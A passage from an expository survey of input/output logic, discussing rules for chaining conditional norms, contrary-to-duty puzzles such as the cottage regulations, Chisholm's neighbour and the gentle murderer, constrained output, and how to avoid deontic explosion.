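A drafter could avoid the problem by writing the information into the conditions. The code would then require the rescuers to block the east shaft if they know the miners are there, to block the west shaft if they know the miners are there, and to block neither if they don't know. All four operations handle these norms correctly, as long as the input includes what the rescuers know. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the corresponding account of "ought". An adviser who knows that the miners are in the east shaft can say to the rescuers, "No, you ought to block the east shaft." The adviser is disagreeing with them, which would make no sense if "ought" referred only to what the rescuers know. This is a good objection to a theory of English, but it is much weaker against a rescue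 manual, which only has to give instructions the rescuers can follow.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to deny that modus ponens is valid in general. This challenges detachment, the starting point of input/output logic. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that one can solve the puzzle without giving up modus ponens. The debate continues in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2025), which returns to how words like "ought" depend on a body of information.

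### Three rules for chaining

Out3 doesn't reason by cases, but it also yields a contradiction in the disarmament example. Given d↔w, the code requires ¬d. Out3 treats this obligation as if we had already fulfilled it, and ¬d together with d↔w implies ¬w. The norm for peacetime then requires d. In other words, we ought to be armed, weapons would bring peace, and in peacetime we ought to be disarmed. Whether this inference is fair depends on whether an obligation may trigger further norms before anyone has fulfilled it.

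There are several ways to chain norms:

| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| T, plain transitivity | deriving (a,y) from (a,x) and (x,y) |
| CT, cumulative transitivity | deriving (a,y) from (a,x) and (a∧x, y) |
| ACT, aggregative cumulative transitivity | deriving (a, x∧y) from the same two pairs as CT |

T requires the obligation x to trigger the norm for y by itself, whereas CT also lets the fact a contribute. Suppose metro passengers must hold a ticket, and people who travel by metro with a ticket must show it on request. T can't connect these norms, because it would need an obligation to travel by metro with a ticket, and nobody has to travel by metro. CT can connect them, because it combines the fact that someone is travelling by metro with their obligation to hold a ticket.

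The rules are closely related:

- CT and SI give T, as in the derivation about ID cards.
- ACT and WO give CT. ACT gives (a, x∧y), and WO drops x.
- CT and AND give ACT. CT gives (a,y), and AND puts x back.
- ACT and SI give AND. From (a,y), SI gives (a∧x, y), and ACT combines this with (a,x) to give (a, x∧y).

Parent and van der Torre also list a derivation of CT from T and SI, but it fails in the metro example. The derivation also needs AND and the identity rule ID, which together derive (a, a∧x) from (a,x) and so make the travelling an obligation. Out3 and out4 without throughput don't have ID, so for them CT is strictly stronger than T.

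By contrast, CT and ACT are interchangeable in any system that has AND and WO, as out3 and out4 do. Swapping them makes a difference only if one also removes another rule.

### Why codes need some chaining

In *Sing and Dance!*, Parent and van der Torre defend chaining as a way to connect the parts of a legal system. Criminal law may require officials to enter a grand larceny in the offender's criminal record, while administrative law bars people with a criminal record from public office. Neither branch of law links the larceny to public office on its own, so we need some form of transitivity to derive the bar on holding office from the larceny.

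If the entry is already in the record, it is a fact, and out1 can apply the bar directly. Chaining matters only when the officials haven't made the entry yet or have forgotten to. Without it, a thief could take office because of a clerk's mistake. Few people would want that. Lawyers in the English tradition have a maxim for such situations, "equity regards as done what ought to be done." Chaining also has a long history in deontic logic. *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (Parent and van der Torre, 2014) notes that the preference-based logic of conditional obligation, associated with Bengt Hansson and David Lewis among others, validates deontic detachment too.

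### Hearty meals without exercise

Against this, Parent and van der Torre repeat an example from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day. If you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. Does it follow that you ought to eat heartily?

With x for exercising and y for eating heartily, the code is {(⊤,x), (x,y)}. Out1 and out2 require you to exercise, but require hearty meals only if you do exercise. Out3 and out4 require both whatever you do. SI then gives (¬x, y), a duty to eat heartily if you don't exercise, which can't be right because the meals are meant to fuel the exercise.

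Parent and van der Torre cite other counterexamples by R. N. McLaughlin in 1955, Sven Ove Hansson in 1997 and Makinson himself in 1999, the year before he and van der Torre published out3. They think all of these rest on the intuition that the duty to do y lapses when people violate the duty to do x. The duty to eat heartily, for example, exists because of the exercise, so there is no reason for it without the exercise. The case of the forgetful clerk is different, since the thief is barred from office because of the theft, and the missing entry doesn't make him any more suitable.

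Chaining can also produce an obligation that contradicts the condition it started from. In Makinson's Möbius strip example, if you invite Alice to dinner you ought to invite Bob, if you invite Bob you ought to invite Carol, and if you invite Carol you ought not to invite Alice. Under out3, once you have invited Alice, you ought to invite Bob and Carol and ought not to invite Alice. Makinson wanted the obligations about Bob and Carol without the one about Alice. Parent and van der Torre point out that one could also welcome the obligation about Alice, since it shows that inviting her was a violation. They find no consensus on the example, so it is weaker evidence against chaining than the hearty meals example.

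### Keeping the earlier duty in the conclusion

ACT chains norms without detaching the later duty from the earlier one. In Broome's example, it lets us derive (⊤, x∧y), that you ought to exercise hard and eat heartily, from (⊤,x) and (x,y). (SI isn't needed, because ⊤∧x is equivalent to x.) Someone who eats heartily but doesn't exercise has done nothing that this obligation requires. Parent and van der Torre think the conclusion is correct and that the usual counterexamples to CT no longer work, because ACT keeps track of the obligations that later ones depend on.

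But WO would let us derive "eat heartily" directly from "exercise and eat heartily", and ACT would again be no different from CT. Parent and van der Torre therefore give up WO and only allow a head to be replaced by a logically equivalent sentence. In their system, the exercise code requires x and x∧y but not y. However, a single norm requiring passengers to hold a ticket and be able to show it no longer yields a separate duty to hold one, so drafters who want both duties have to write two norms.

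In *Cumulative Aggregation*, Ambrossio, Parent and van der Torre show the mechanism without propositional logic, treating conditions and requirements as sets of items. Given the norms "X if A" and "Y if B", their rule derives both X and Y from A together with whatever in B isn't in X. For the exercise norms, A is empty, X and B each contain only the exercise, and Y contains only the meal. Removing X from B leaves nothing, so exercising and eating heartily are obligatory together without any facts. If the rule just combined the two conditions, the joint obligation would hold only for people who exercise. ACT is the special case where B consists of A and X together. Ambrossio and colleagues leave open whether it is ultimately the right form of transitivity.

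ACT keeps the combined duty in force even after somebody has decided to ignore the first duty in the chain. Hansson, crediting Ingmar Pörn, describes a man who ought to attend a meeting on 5 August. He also ought to send a note on 2 August explaining his absence if, and only if, he will be absent. On 2 August he is able to go but doesn't intend to. He reasons that he ought to change his mind, "forbear note-writing, and attend the meeting". ACT supports this reasoning, since it yields the joint duty to attend and not send a note. CT also yields a separate duty not to send a note, which he could fulfil by staying at home without telling anybody.

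Parent and van der Torre acknowledge that the new rule also has problems. Under the metro code that includes the rule about dog leads, out3 required even a ticketless traveller without a dog to use a lead, because the broken norm made the whole code apply. ACT has the same fault, except that it yields a joint duty to hold a ticket and use a lead. Stolpe had noticed that CT creates such irrelevant obligations, and concluded that T is better suited to norms. T avoids this one, because holding a ticket doesn't imply having a dog. But T still requires people who don't exercise to eat hearty meals, so Parent and van der Torre reject his remedy.

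ACT also produces the pragmatic oddity. If a cottage ought not to have a dog, but ought to have a warning sign if it does, then a cottage with a dog ought to have both a warning sign and no dog. Parent and van der Torre are less sure that a logic should always block this, since people who don't pay a tax usually have to pay both the tax and a fine.

One of their proposed repairs is "backtesting". An obligation passes if it follows from some part of what the facts imply that is consistent with fulfilling it. The duty to hold a ticket passes, because it follows from the fact of travelling alone. The duty to have no dog and a warning sign fails, because a sign is required only if there is a dog. But the duty to hold a ticket and use a lead still passes. The missing ticket implies the weaker statement "no ticket or a dog". Given only this and the fact of travelling, the traveller ought to hold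 a ticket. If the weaker statement is true and the traveller holds a ticket, the traveller has a dog, so ACT adds the lead. Both statements are consistent with fulfilling the combined duty, since both are true of a passenger with a ticket, a dog and a lead. Parent and van der Torre also suggest replacing classical logic with a weaker one, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. That removes the irrelevant duty but not the pragmatic oddity.

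With ACT, the disarmament code still yields the impossible requirement to be both armed and disarmed. But without WO, this doesn't make everything else obligatory.

### Whether the counterexamples refute CT

A defender of ordinary chaining can accept everything Broome says about people who don't exercise. Out3 describes what someone who fulfils all the duties in the code will do, and that person both exercises and eats heartily. Deriving the absurd conclusion that people who don't exercise ought to eat heartily also requires SI, which carries the duty over to a situation where someone has violated the norm it rests on. The consistency constraints that Makinson and van der Torre added to the framework block some applications of SI. If the input is ¬x, they set aside the norm requiring exercise, so nothing triggers the norm about meals.

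This is a good answer for people who have already given up exercise. It is less convincing for someone who hasn't decided yet, because "eat heartily" is still a duty in its own right under out3. A person who eats heartily and then skips the exercise appears to have done half of what the code requires, but has only overeaten. ACT describes this situation better. For someone who uses the output only as a complete plan, the difference hardly matters, and CT has the advantage of keeping WO.

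### Which codes suit which rules

OR suits codes whose conditions describe facts that the regulated choice can't change, such as a person's age, a crate's origin or the ownership of a cottage. Much of tax and customs law is like this. OR is unsuitable when a norm applies only after someone has proved its condition, because someone can prove that one of two things happened without proving which. It is also unsuitable for medical guidelines, rescue plans and moral advice under uncertainty, unless the conditions describe what the decision-maker knows.

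Ordinary chaining fits codes where one office relies on another to do its duty, as with the criminal record. But a code can also contain norms that chaining does not suit. Suppose a company ought to get a licence, and licence holders must file a yearly return. A company that never got a licence has broken the licensing rule, but it would be strange to fine it for the missing returns as well. For this pair of norms, out1 or out2 is better, since neither derives the duty to file from the unfulfilled duty to get a licence.

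ACT works best for moral advice and treatment plans, where steps often have value only in combination. Parent and van der Torre mention patients whose chemotherapy requires a drug to keep their white blood cell count at a safe level. The drug may be pointless without the chemotherapy, so the natural duty is to give both. The chemotherapy also depends on the drug, since doctors postpone treatment if they can't keep the count safe. ACT doesn't capture this second dependence, because it keeps a separate duty to give chemotherapy. Parent and van der Torre have to rank the norms by importance to get the right result.

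When it is unclear whether a code supports OR or CT, the weaker operation is safer, because adding a norm to the code never removes an obligation under any of the four operations. If out1 misses a consequence that the legislature wants, such as the bar on thieves holding office, the legislature can enact it as a separate norm. But if out4 produces an unwanted duty, the drafters have to rewrite existing norms.

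## What ought to be done once a norm has been broken?

Many norms apply only when somebody has broken another one. Borrowers who keep a library book too long have to pay a fine, and people who break a promise ought to apologise. Deontic logicians call these contrary-to-duty norms. Parent and van der Torre define (b,y) as contrary-to-duty with respect to (a,x) if b and x contradict each other, so b can be true only when the requirement x has failed. The problem is to work out what a code requires of someone who has already violated part of it, and even simple-minded output gives the wrong answer.

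The standard test case comes from a set of imaginary cottage regulations that Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot published in 1996. Makinson and van der Torre adapt it to two norms. Fences and dogs are forbidden at a cottage, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway has to put up a fence and a warning sign. With f for "there is a fence", d for "there is a dog" and w for "there is a warning sign", the code is

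G = {(⊤, ¬(f∨d)), (d, f∧w)}.

Most examples in the literature involve side issues such as causality, the passage of time, or the rules CT and OR. Makinson and van der Torre chose the cottage example because it avoids all of these.

Suppose the cottage has a dog. Both norms then apply, and out1 requires a fence and a warning sign, which is sensible. It also requires that there be no dog, which is no help to an owner who can't get rid of it. Worse, it requires that there be no fence:

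1. (⊤, ¬(f∨d)) is in the code.
2. (⊤, ¬f) follows by WO, since having neither a fence nor a dog implies having no fence.
3. (d, ¬f) follows by SI.

AND combines line 3 with the dog norm (d, f∧w) to require both having a fence and not having one. WO then makes every sentence obligatory.

### Why SI can't simply go

Step 3 applies the ban on fences to a cottage that ought to have one, so one possible response is to drop SI. For out1, this means removing the inner Cn and defining the output as Cn(G(A)), so that a norm applies only if its body is literally one of the given facts. When the only fact is d, the output is then Cn(f∧w), as it should be.

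Makinson and van der Torre call this remedy "very heavy-handed", because we need to know when SI is justified as well as when it isn't. *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic* (Li, Yu and van der Torre, 2025) gives an example of the problem. Without SI, an unconditional ban on killing doesn't yield a duty not to kill when it is cloudy, because "it is cloudy" isn't logically equivalent to ⊤. Likewise, the ban on fences and dogs would no longer bind a cottage owner once the weather was added to the input.

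A less drastic remedy would allow SI only when the requirement can be fulfilled under the new condition. This blocks the step from (⊤, ¬(f∨d)) to (d, ¬(f∨d)), because a cottage with a dog can't be a cottage with neither a fence nor a dog. But it doesn't block the derivation above. WO first reduces the ban to (⊤, ¬f), and a cottage with a dog can lack a fence, so we can still derive (d, ¬f) under the restricted rule. Parent and van der Torre find the same failure in an example about a murderer who ought to kill gently. A successful test must therefore also check the norms behind the conclusion, and here the only norm behind "no fence" is one that the dog already violates.

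### Constrained output

Makinson and van der Torre introduced such a test in 2001, adapting a technique from the logic of belief change. They remove norms from the code, but no more than necessary, until the output of the rest is consistent with the situation. Besides the code G and the input A, the method needs a set C of constraints, statements that the output must be consistent with. The method works with any of the output operations.

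The maxfamily of G, A and C is the set of all maximal parts G′ of the code for which out(G′,A) is consistent with C. "Maximal" means that putting back any of the missing norms would destroy the consistency. The outfamily is the set of outputs that these parts produce:

outfamily(G,A,C) = {out(G′,A) : G′ ∈ maxfamily(G,A,C)}.

For contrary-to-duty problems, Makinson and van der Torre let the constraints be the facts themselves, so C = A.

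The cottage code has only four parts to check. With d as both input and constraint, and out1 as the operation, they give the following results:

- The whole code fails, because its output is contradictory.
- The ban on fences and dogs fails by itself, because it yields ¬d, which contradicts d.
- The dog norm passes by itself, with the output Cn(f∧w).
- The empty code passes too, but it isn't maximal, because one can add the dog norm to it.

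The maxfamily therefore has one member, {(d, f∧w)}, and the outfamily has one member, Cn(f∧w). The owner ought to have a fence and a warning sign.

SI still works where it does no harm. If the only fact is that it is cloudy, the whole code passes and the ban on fences and dogs applies as usual. Suppose the regulations also require every cottage to have a smoke alarm. When there is a dog, the maximal part of the code contains both the dog norm and the alarm norm, so cottages with dogs still need smoke alarms.

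Often the maxfamily has several members with different outputs, and there are two common ways to combine these into a single answer. The cautious reading, often called "skeptical", takes the intersection, so a sentence is obligatory if it belongs to every output. The bold reading, often called "credulous", takes the union, so a sentence is obligatory if it belongs to at least one output. If one output contains f and another contains ¬f, the bold reading makes both obligatory. It doesn't make everything obligatory, because no single output contains the contradiction f∧¬f. But nobody can comply with both obligations, so the bold reading is more useful for finding which demands have some support in the code than for deciding what to do. Makinson and van der Torre also mention choosing one of the outputs, which requires some reason to prefer it.

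The bold reading has a simple counterpart in derivations. A sentence x is obligatory in situation a if (a,x) is derivable from norms whose joint output for a is consistent with a. A stricter policy would check consistency at every step. Makinson and van der Torre proved that this changes nothing for operations without OR, but it can matter for the others. Suppose a light ought to be off if it is on, and ought to be off if it is already off. With l for "the light is on", the norms are (l, ¬l) and (¬l, ¬l), and OR derives (⊤, ¬l), that the light ought to be off. This conclusion passes a check made only at the end, since ¬l is consistent with ⊤. Under the stricter policy the derivation fails at its first line, because l contradicts ¬l. *Adaptive Logic Characterizations of Input/output Logic* (Straßer, Beirlaen and van de Putte, 2016) gives constrained output its own proof theory, with "dynamic"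 proofs in which later steps can cancel earlier conclusions.

### Consistent with itself or with the facts?

An output can be consistent in itself and still contradict the facts. Suppose you ought to keep your promise, and if you don't, you ought to apologise. Let p stand for keeping the promise and s for apologising. The code is {(⊤,p), (¬p,s)}, and the fact is ¬p. Out1 yields Cn(p,s), which is consistent but contains p, and p contradicts the fact ¬p.

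If C is empty, the output only has to be consistent in itself. The whole code meets this condition, so you ought to keep the promise and apologise. If C = {¬p}, the norm about keeping promises must be removed, and the output is Cn(s), which means you ought to apologise.

The better answer depends on whether it is too late to comply. If you promised to phone your mother on her birthday and the day is over, you can only apologise. If it is still afternoon and you just don't feel like phoning, it may be accurate to say that you are not keeping the promise, but you can still phone, and a duty only to apologise would let you off too lightly.

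Makinson and van der Torre raise this as an open doubt about their own definition, using a milder version of the cottage code in which a dog requires only a warning sign. Without constraints, a cottage with a dog ought to have no fence, no dog and a warning sign. These requirements are consistent with one another, so there may be no need to remove any norms. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that removing norms may be right if the dog's presence is "unalterably true", but not if the owner can still change it.

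The definition allows both views, because C doesn't have to equal A. A user can put all the facts into A and only the settled ones into C. But the logic doesn't determine which facts are settled, so someone has to decide this before the calculation begins.

Using every fact as a constraint (C = A) gives odd results for norms that require change. The norm (l, ¬l), "if the light is on, turn it off", applies only when l is a fact, and its output then contradicts that fact, so the method sets the norm aside whenever it is needed. Parent and van der Torre avoid this kind of problem by using different letters for different times. If l₁ means that the light is on now and l₂ that it is on a moment later, the norm becomes (l₁, ¬l₂), and its output no longer contradicts the input.

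Constraining the output by the facts also removes the evidence that anyone has done wrong. In the promise example, the output contains the duty to apologise but not the violated duty that makes an apology appropriate. Parent and van der Torre hold that violating an obligation can't by itself cancel it, since drivers who exceed the speed limit still ought to obey it. One way to respect this is to calculate the output twice, with an empty C to find which duties people have violated and with C = A to find what they should do next.

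According to Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), the constraint on the output alone is for dilemmas, while the constraint on input and output together is for contrary-to-duty reasoning. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues combine each constraint with all eight of their output operations. The two constraints coincide for throughput operations, which already return the facts as outputs, so there are twelve distinct constrained operations.

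### Dinner invitations

In Makinson's Möbius strip of dinner invitations, several parts of a code pass the test. The code is {(a,b), (b,c), (c,¬a)}, where a, b and c stand for inviting Alice, Bob and Carol, and you have invited Alice.

Under out3, the whole code yields b, c and ¬a, and ¬a contradicts the fact a. Removing any one of the three norms restores consistency, so the maxfamily has three members:

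| Norm set aside | What the remaining norms require |
|---|---|
| (c,¬a): if Carol, not Alice | invite Bob and Carol |
| (b,c): if Bob, then Carol | invite Bob |
| (a,b): if Alice, then Bob | nothing beyond logical truths |

The three outputs are nested. The bold reading requires you to invite Bob and Carol, as Makinson originally wanted, while the cautious reading doesn't require you to invite anybody.

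The result also depends on the output operation. Under out1, the whole code yields only the duty to invite Bob, so there is no clash and no norm has to be dropped. Programmers therefore can't always save work by checking whether the facts are consistent with the materialization m(G). In this example the facts are inconsistent with m(G), because the conditionals a→b, b→c and c→¬a together imply ¬a. Makinson and van der Torre show that this shortcut is reliable for whole codes only under out4 and its throughput version. For a minimal set of norms that yields a particular obligation, it is reliable under every operation except out2.

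One could repair the cautious reading by discarding any output that is part of a larger one. Then only the duty to invite Bob and Carol would remain. The dinner party only weakly supports this repair, since there is no consensus about whom one should invite. A variant from Parent and van der Torre supports it better. A man ought to help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, but he doesn't tell them. With h for helping and t for telling, the code is {(⊤,h), (h,t)} and the fact is ¬t. Under out3 the norms together yield t, so one of them must be set aside. Setting aside (h,t) leaves a duty to help, while setting aside (⊤,h) leaves no duties at all. The cautious reading therefore implies, absurdly, that the man has no duty to help his neighbours because he didn't tell them he was coming. Discarding the smaller output restores that duty.

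But the repair can also discard a reasonable option. Parent and van der Torre take another example from the philosopher John Horty, in which you ought to turn the heating on, you ought to open the window, and if the heating is on, you ought not to open the window. There are three ways to make this code consistent by removing one norm:

- Without the norm linking the two, you ought to turn on the heating and open the window.
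- Without the norm about opening the window, you ought to turn on the heating and keep the window shut.
- Without the norm about turning on the heating, you ought to open the window.

One output requires only an open window, and it is contained in another that requires both an open window and heating. If we discard the smaller output, both remaining outputs require heating, so heating is obligatory on the cautious reading. If we keep it, the cautious reading requires only that you turn on the heating or open the window. Leaving the heating off and opening the window violates just one norm, as do the other two options, so there is no obvious reason to exclude it. Parent and van der Torre leave open whether the example has two alternatives or three.

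### Chisholm's neighbour

The man with the neighbours comes from a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The full version has a third norm, that if the man doesn't go to help, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The code is

G = {(⊤,h), (h,t), (¬h,¬t)},

and the fact is ¬h, that he isn't going.

Without constraints, out3 makes everything obligatory. Chaining (⊤,h) and (h,t) gives (⊤,t), and SI turns this into (¬h,t), so the man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he isn't. Combining this with (¬h,¬t) by AND gives a contradiction. This is the wrong result, since Parent and van der Torre report a consensus that Chisholm's norms are coherent.

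Constrained output gives the right result. Any part of the code that contains (⊤,h) yields h, which contradicts ¬h. The other two norms together yield an output consistent with ¬h, and only (¬h,¬t) applies. The single output is Cn(¬t), so the man ought not to say he is coming.

In *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL* (2026), Farjami and Pasetto wrote the definitions of maxfamily, outfamily and both readings in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. They proved that (h,t) and (¬h,¬t) form the only maximal part of Chisholm's code when the man doesn't go, and that "do not tell" is obligatory on both readings. Their proof assumes that the output of these two norms is consistent with the man staying at home. It is, since he can stay at home and not say that he is coming. They also treated the case where he does go. If the output is again assumed to be consistent, the whole code stays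 in place and he ought to help and tell.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues found that this good result is fragile. Suppose somebody adds the norm (⊤,t), "tell them you are coming", to the code. Chaining already yields this norm, so adding it makes no difference to unconstrained out3, whatever the facts. But it does change the constrained output. The norm (⊤,h) still has to go, and (⊤,t) now clashes with (¬h,¬t). There are two maximal parts:

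- {(⊤,t), (h,t)}, with the output Cn(t)
- {(h,t), (¬h,¬t)}, with the output Cn(¬t)

The bold reading now requires the man both to tell and not to tell, and the cautious reading requires neither.

This is because a derived norm depends on the norms it comes from. When (⊤,t) is only a consequence of the code, removing the duty to help also removes the duty to tell. If (⊤,t) is written into the code, it survives that removal. This makes sense if the legislature wants people to announce a visit whether or not they intend to make it, but it is a nuisance if an editor added the norm only to spell out what the code already implied.

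The rule ACT, used without WO, avoids this particular problem. It derives (⊤, h∧t), meaning that the man ought to help and tell, but it does not derive a separate duty to tell. Adding (⊤, h∧t) to the code is harmless because a man who stays at home violates it too, so the method sets it aside along with the duty to help.

### Does the wording of the code matter too much?

Rewording a norm can have the same effect as adding one. Makinson and van der Torre split the cottage's ban on fences and dogs into two norms, (⊤,¬f) and (⊤,¬d). Without constraints, the split ban yields the same obligations as the original in every situation, but with constraints the obligations differ when there is a dog at the cottage. The table compares the two versions, each with and without the norm that requires a fence and a sign if there is a dog.

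| Code | One norm: no fence or dog | Two norms: no fence; no dog |
|---|---|---|
| With the dog norm | fence and sign | two outputs: no fence; fence and sign |
| Without the dog norm | only logical truths | no fence |

With the dog norm, splitting the ban creates a conflict, because the norm against fences is consistent with having a dog and so now conflicts with the norm requiring a fence. On the cautious reading, the only remaining duty is to have either no fence or a warning sign, which an owner could fulfil by having neither a fence nor a sign.

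Without the dog norm, the method seems to remove too much of the unsplit ban. An owner who gets a dog violates the ban, so the method removes the whole norm, and the owner may then build a fence as well. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether the requirement to have no fence should survive.

They also ask whether dependence on the wording is "a virtue, or a vice". It may be a virtue, because drafters sometimes want several requirements to stand or fall together and sometimes want each to survive the failure of the others. Contracts often contain clauses to settle this, and writing the requirements as one norm or several could serve the same purpose. But in the table, the single norm gives the expected answer only when the code has a rule for dogs, and the split norms give it only when the code doesn't. A drafter would therefore have to know which other norms the code will contain before deciding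 how to write the ban.

A possible remedy is to rewrite every code in a standard form before applying the method. Makinson and van der Torre consider putting each head into conjunctive normal form, a conjunction of simpler clauses, and making each clause a separate norm. This would keep the ban on fences when there is no rule for dogs. They remark that it "looks suspiciously like hacking" and doubt that it would suit other examples of the same form.

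Their doubts are well founded. The remedy always produces the split version of the ban, so it brings back the conflict in the original cottage code. It also separates duties that belong together. A norm requiring someone to exercise hard and eat heartily would become two norms, and a person who didn't exercise would still have to eat heartily. The standard form also isn't unique. "No dog, and no fence" is logically equivalent to "no dog, and either a dog or no fence", and both are conjunctions of the required kind. If there is a dog, splitting the first leaves a duty to have no fence, but splitting the second leaves only a duty to have a dog or no fence, which the owner already satisfies by having a dog.

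### Weakening SI instead

Li and colleagues replace SI with a weaker rule instead of removing norms from the code. They adapt the rule from rational monotony, a principle in preference-based logics of obligation. The weaker rule allows the step from (a, x) to (a∧b, x) unless the code, given a, forbids a∧b. So a duty carries over to a more specific situation unless that situation is itself a violation.

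This rule depends on what the code does not yield, so one can't apply it without already knowing part of the output. For simple-minded output, Li and colleagues solve this by working from the least specific condition, ⊤, towards more specific ones. Each condition keeps the requirements of the norms written for it and inherits the obligations of every weaker condition under which the code doesn't forbid the stronger one. They prove that exactly one output operation satisfies the weaker rule together with WO, AND and a few basic requirements. The same construction doesn't always work with OR or CT.

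In the cottage example, the code forbids fences and dogs under the condition ⊤. The ban carries over to cloudy days because the code doesn't forbid cloudy weather. None of the requirements under ⊤ carry over to a cottage with a dog, since dogs are forbidden, so the only obligations there come from the dog norm, which requires a fence and a sign. Splitting the ban into two norms makes no difference here, because the construction first pools all the requirements that have the same condition.

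Li and colleagues also apply the rule to a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which the duty to tell is unconditional. The code is {(⊤,h), (⊤,t), (¬h,¬t)}. If the man doesn't help, constrained output gives him either conflicting duties or none, as before. The new operation gives only ¬t. They think this is right, because it would be misleading for him to say that he is coming.

To reach this answer, however, their operation takes a drastic step. Because the code forbids staying at home, a man who stays at home is released from all the unconditional duties, even those unrelated to helping. Similarly, if the cottage regulations include an unconditional norm requiring smoke alarms, a cottage with a dog no longer needs one. Constrained output keeps that duty. When the code has no rule for cottages with dogs, the new operation removes as much as constrained output does, since getting a dog again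 cancels the ban on fences. Splitting the ban doesn't help this time. So the new operation is less sensitive to wording, but it lets people who break one unconditional norm escape all the others unless the code restates them.

It also fails when norms conflict but nobody has broken one. In another of Prakken and Sergot's regulations, a cottage next to a cliff should have a fence. Being next to a cliff doesn't violate anything, so the general ban on fences still applies, contradicts the requirement to have one, and makes everything obligatory. Constrained output instead gives one output with a fence and one without. Most people would read the cliff as an exception to the ban and conclude that there should be a fence, but neither method gives that result. Li and colleagues accept the limitation because they designed their system only for broken norms.

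## Which rules must go when norms conflict?

In the example of the cottage beside the cliff, the norms conflict even though nobody has broken a rule. Parents, legislatures and armies all produce such conflicts, and a logic of norms should be able to record one without disturbing the rest of the code. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* notes that the four basic operations can't do this. AND joins the conflicting requirements into a contradiction, and every sentence then follows from it by WO. Deontic logicians call this deontic explosion.

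Several natural restrictions on AND or WO fail to prevent it, and two short proofs show why.

### Honour your father or your mother

In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed restricting AND. "Ought" implies "can", and nobody can both honour their mother and not honour her, so two conflicting duties shouldn't combine into a duty to do both. But van Fraassen still wanted to combine duties that don't conflict. His rule, restricted conjunction, allows the step from (a,x) and (a,y) to (a, x∧y) only if x∧y is consistent.

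The usual illustration, from van der Torre and Tan's *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (2000), is a pair of commandments: "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother". With f for honouring your father and m for honouring your mother, it seems that you ought to honour your father, and the restricted rule delivers this:

1. (⊤, f∨m) is in the code.
2. (⊤, ¬m) is in the code.
3. (⊤, f∧¬m) follows by restricted conjunction, since f∨m and ¬m are consistent with each other and together amount to f∧¬m.
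4. (⊤, f) follows by WO.

Now suppose the commandments conflict directly: "honour your mother" and "do not honour your mother". Restricted conjunction refuses to join them. But let q be any unrelated sentence, such as "you burn down the barn":

1. (⊤, m) is in the code.
2. (⊤, ¬m) is in the code.
3. (⊤, m∨q) follows from line 1 by WO.
4. (⊤, ¬m∧q) follows from lines 2 and 3 by restricted conjunction.
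5. (⊤, q) follows by WO.

So you ought to burn down the barn. If q contradicts ¬m, we can weaken line 2 instead of line 1, so every consistent sentence becomes obligatory.

The two derivations have the same form and differ only in where the "or" comes from. In the first, somebody commanded "father or mother", whereas in the second, "mother or barn" is a by-product of the command about the mother. Van Fraassen wondered whether a logic of ought-statements could capture this difference, or whether it would have to refer to the commands themselves. Input/output logic keeps the commands in the code G, but its derivation rules treat a derived pair the same as one that somebody enacted.

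Parent and van der Torre show that another repair, keeping the undisputed parts of conflicting norms, also leads to explosion if logically equivalent norms must have the same effect. Suppose one officer orders you to guard the gate and clean the kitchen, and another orders you not to guard the gate but to write a report. It seems you should at least clean the kitchen and write the report. But the command m is equivalent to m∧(m∨q), and ¬m is equivalent to ¬m∧(¬m∨q). The undisputed parts are then m∨q and ¬m∨q, which together are equivalent to q, whatever q is.

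### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a related puzzle in 1984. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if Smith does kill Jones, he ought to do it gently. With k for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith acts gently", the code is

G = {(⊤, ¬k), (k, k∧g)}.

Suppose Smith kills Jones. Strengthening the input (SI) turns the ban on killing into (k, ¬k), meaning that if Smith kills Jones, he must not kill him. The AND rule combines this with (k, k∧g), the norm that if Smith kills Jones, he must do it gently, and the result is a contradictory obligation. Weakening the output (WO) then makes everything obligatory.

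Allowing SI only when the requirement can still be fulfilled fails here for the same reason as it did for the cottage:

1. (⊤, ¬(k∧g)) follows from the ban by WO, since someone who doesn't kill doesn't kill gently.
2. (k, ¬(k∧g)) follows by the restricted SI, since it is possible to kill without being gentle.
3. AND combines line 2 with (k, k∧g) into a contradiction.

Restricting AND as well doesn't help. Line 2 and the norm about gentleness conflict directly, so the argument about the barn applies to them. Van der Torre and Tan trace the problem to the duty in line 2, which comes from the ban on killing, yet which a killer can fulfil only by killing brutally.

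According to Parent and van der Torre, deontic logicians agree that Forrester's two norms are coherent. In the direct conflict about the mother, the norms cannot all be followed, whereas Smith could have complied with both of Forrester's norms by not killing anyone. A good logic should therefore avoid explosion in both examples and preferably distinguish them.

Some philosophers have tried to explain away Forrester's puzzle instead. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that "gently" describes the killing, so the second norm requires the killing to be gentle but doesn't require a killing. This suggests writing the norm as the pair (k, g) instead of (k, k∧g). Simple-minded output then gives ¬k and g, which are consistent. This reading of the adverb is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the cottage example, where one norm forbids a fence and another requires one if there is a dog.

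### Two impossibility results

In 2017 Parent and van der Torre turned these examples into general results. They begin by dividing the output into two parts. An obligation x in out(G,A) is violated if ¬x follows from the facts A, and the others are still open. Their non-explosion condition, which they call paraconsistency, concerns only the open ones:

For any set of norms G, input set A and formula x, if x is in out(G,A) and A does not entail ¬x, then there is a subset M of G such that x is in out(M,A) and out(M,A) is consistent with A.

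Every open obligation must come from some part of the code whose whole output is consistent with the facts. A contradiction such as m∧¬m counts as violated because its negation is a logical truth. An operation may therefore output it as a sign of a dilemma, as long as nothing else follows.

An operation that never outputs anything would meet this condition trivially, so the proofs need two more assumptions. The printed proofs use both without stating them, although both are among the ten properties the paper recommends. The first is a narrow form of factual detachment, by which x is in out(G,a) whenever (a,x) is in G. The second is an upper limit on the output, by which out(G,A) is always contained in Cn(m(G) ∪ A), the set of consequences of the facts and the materialized code.

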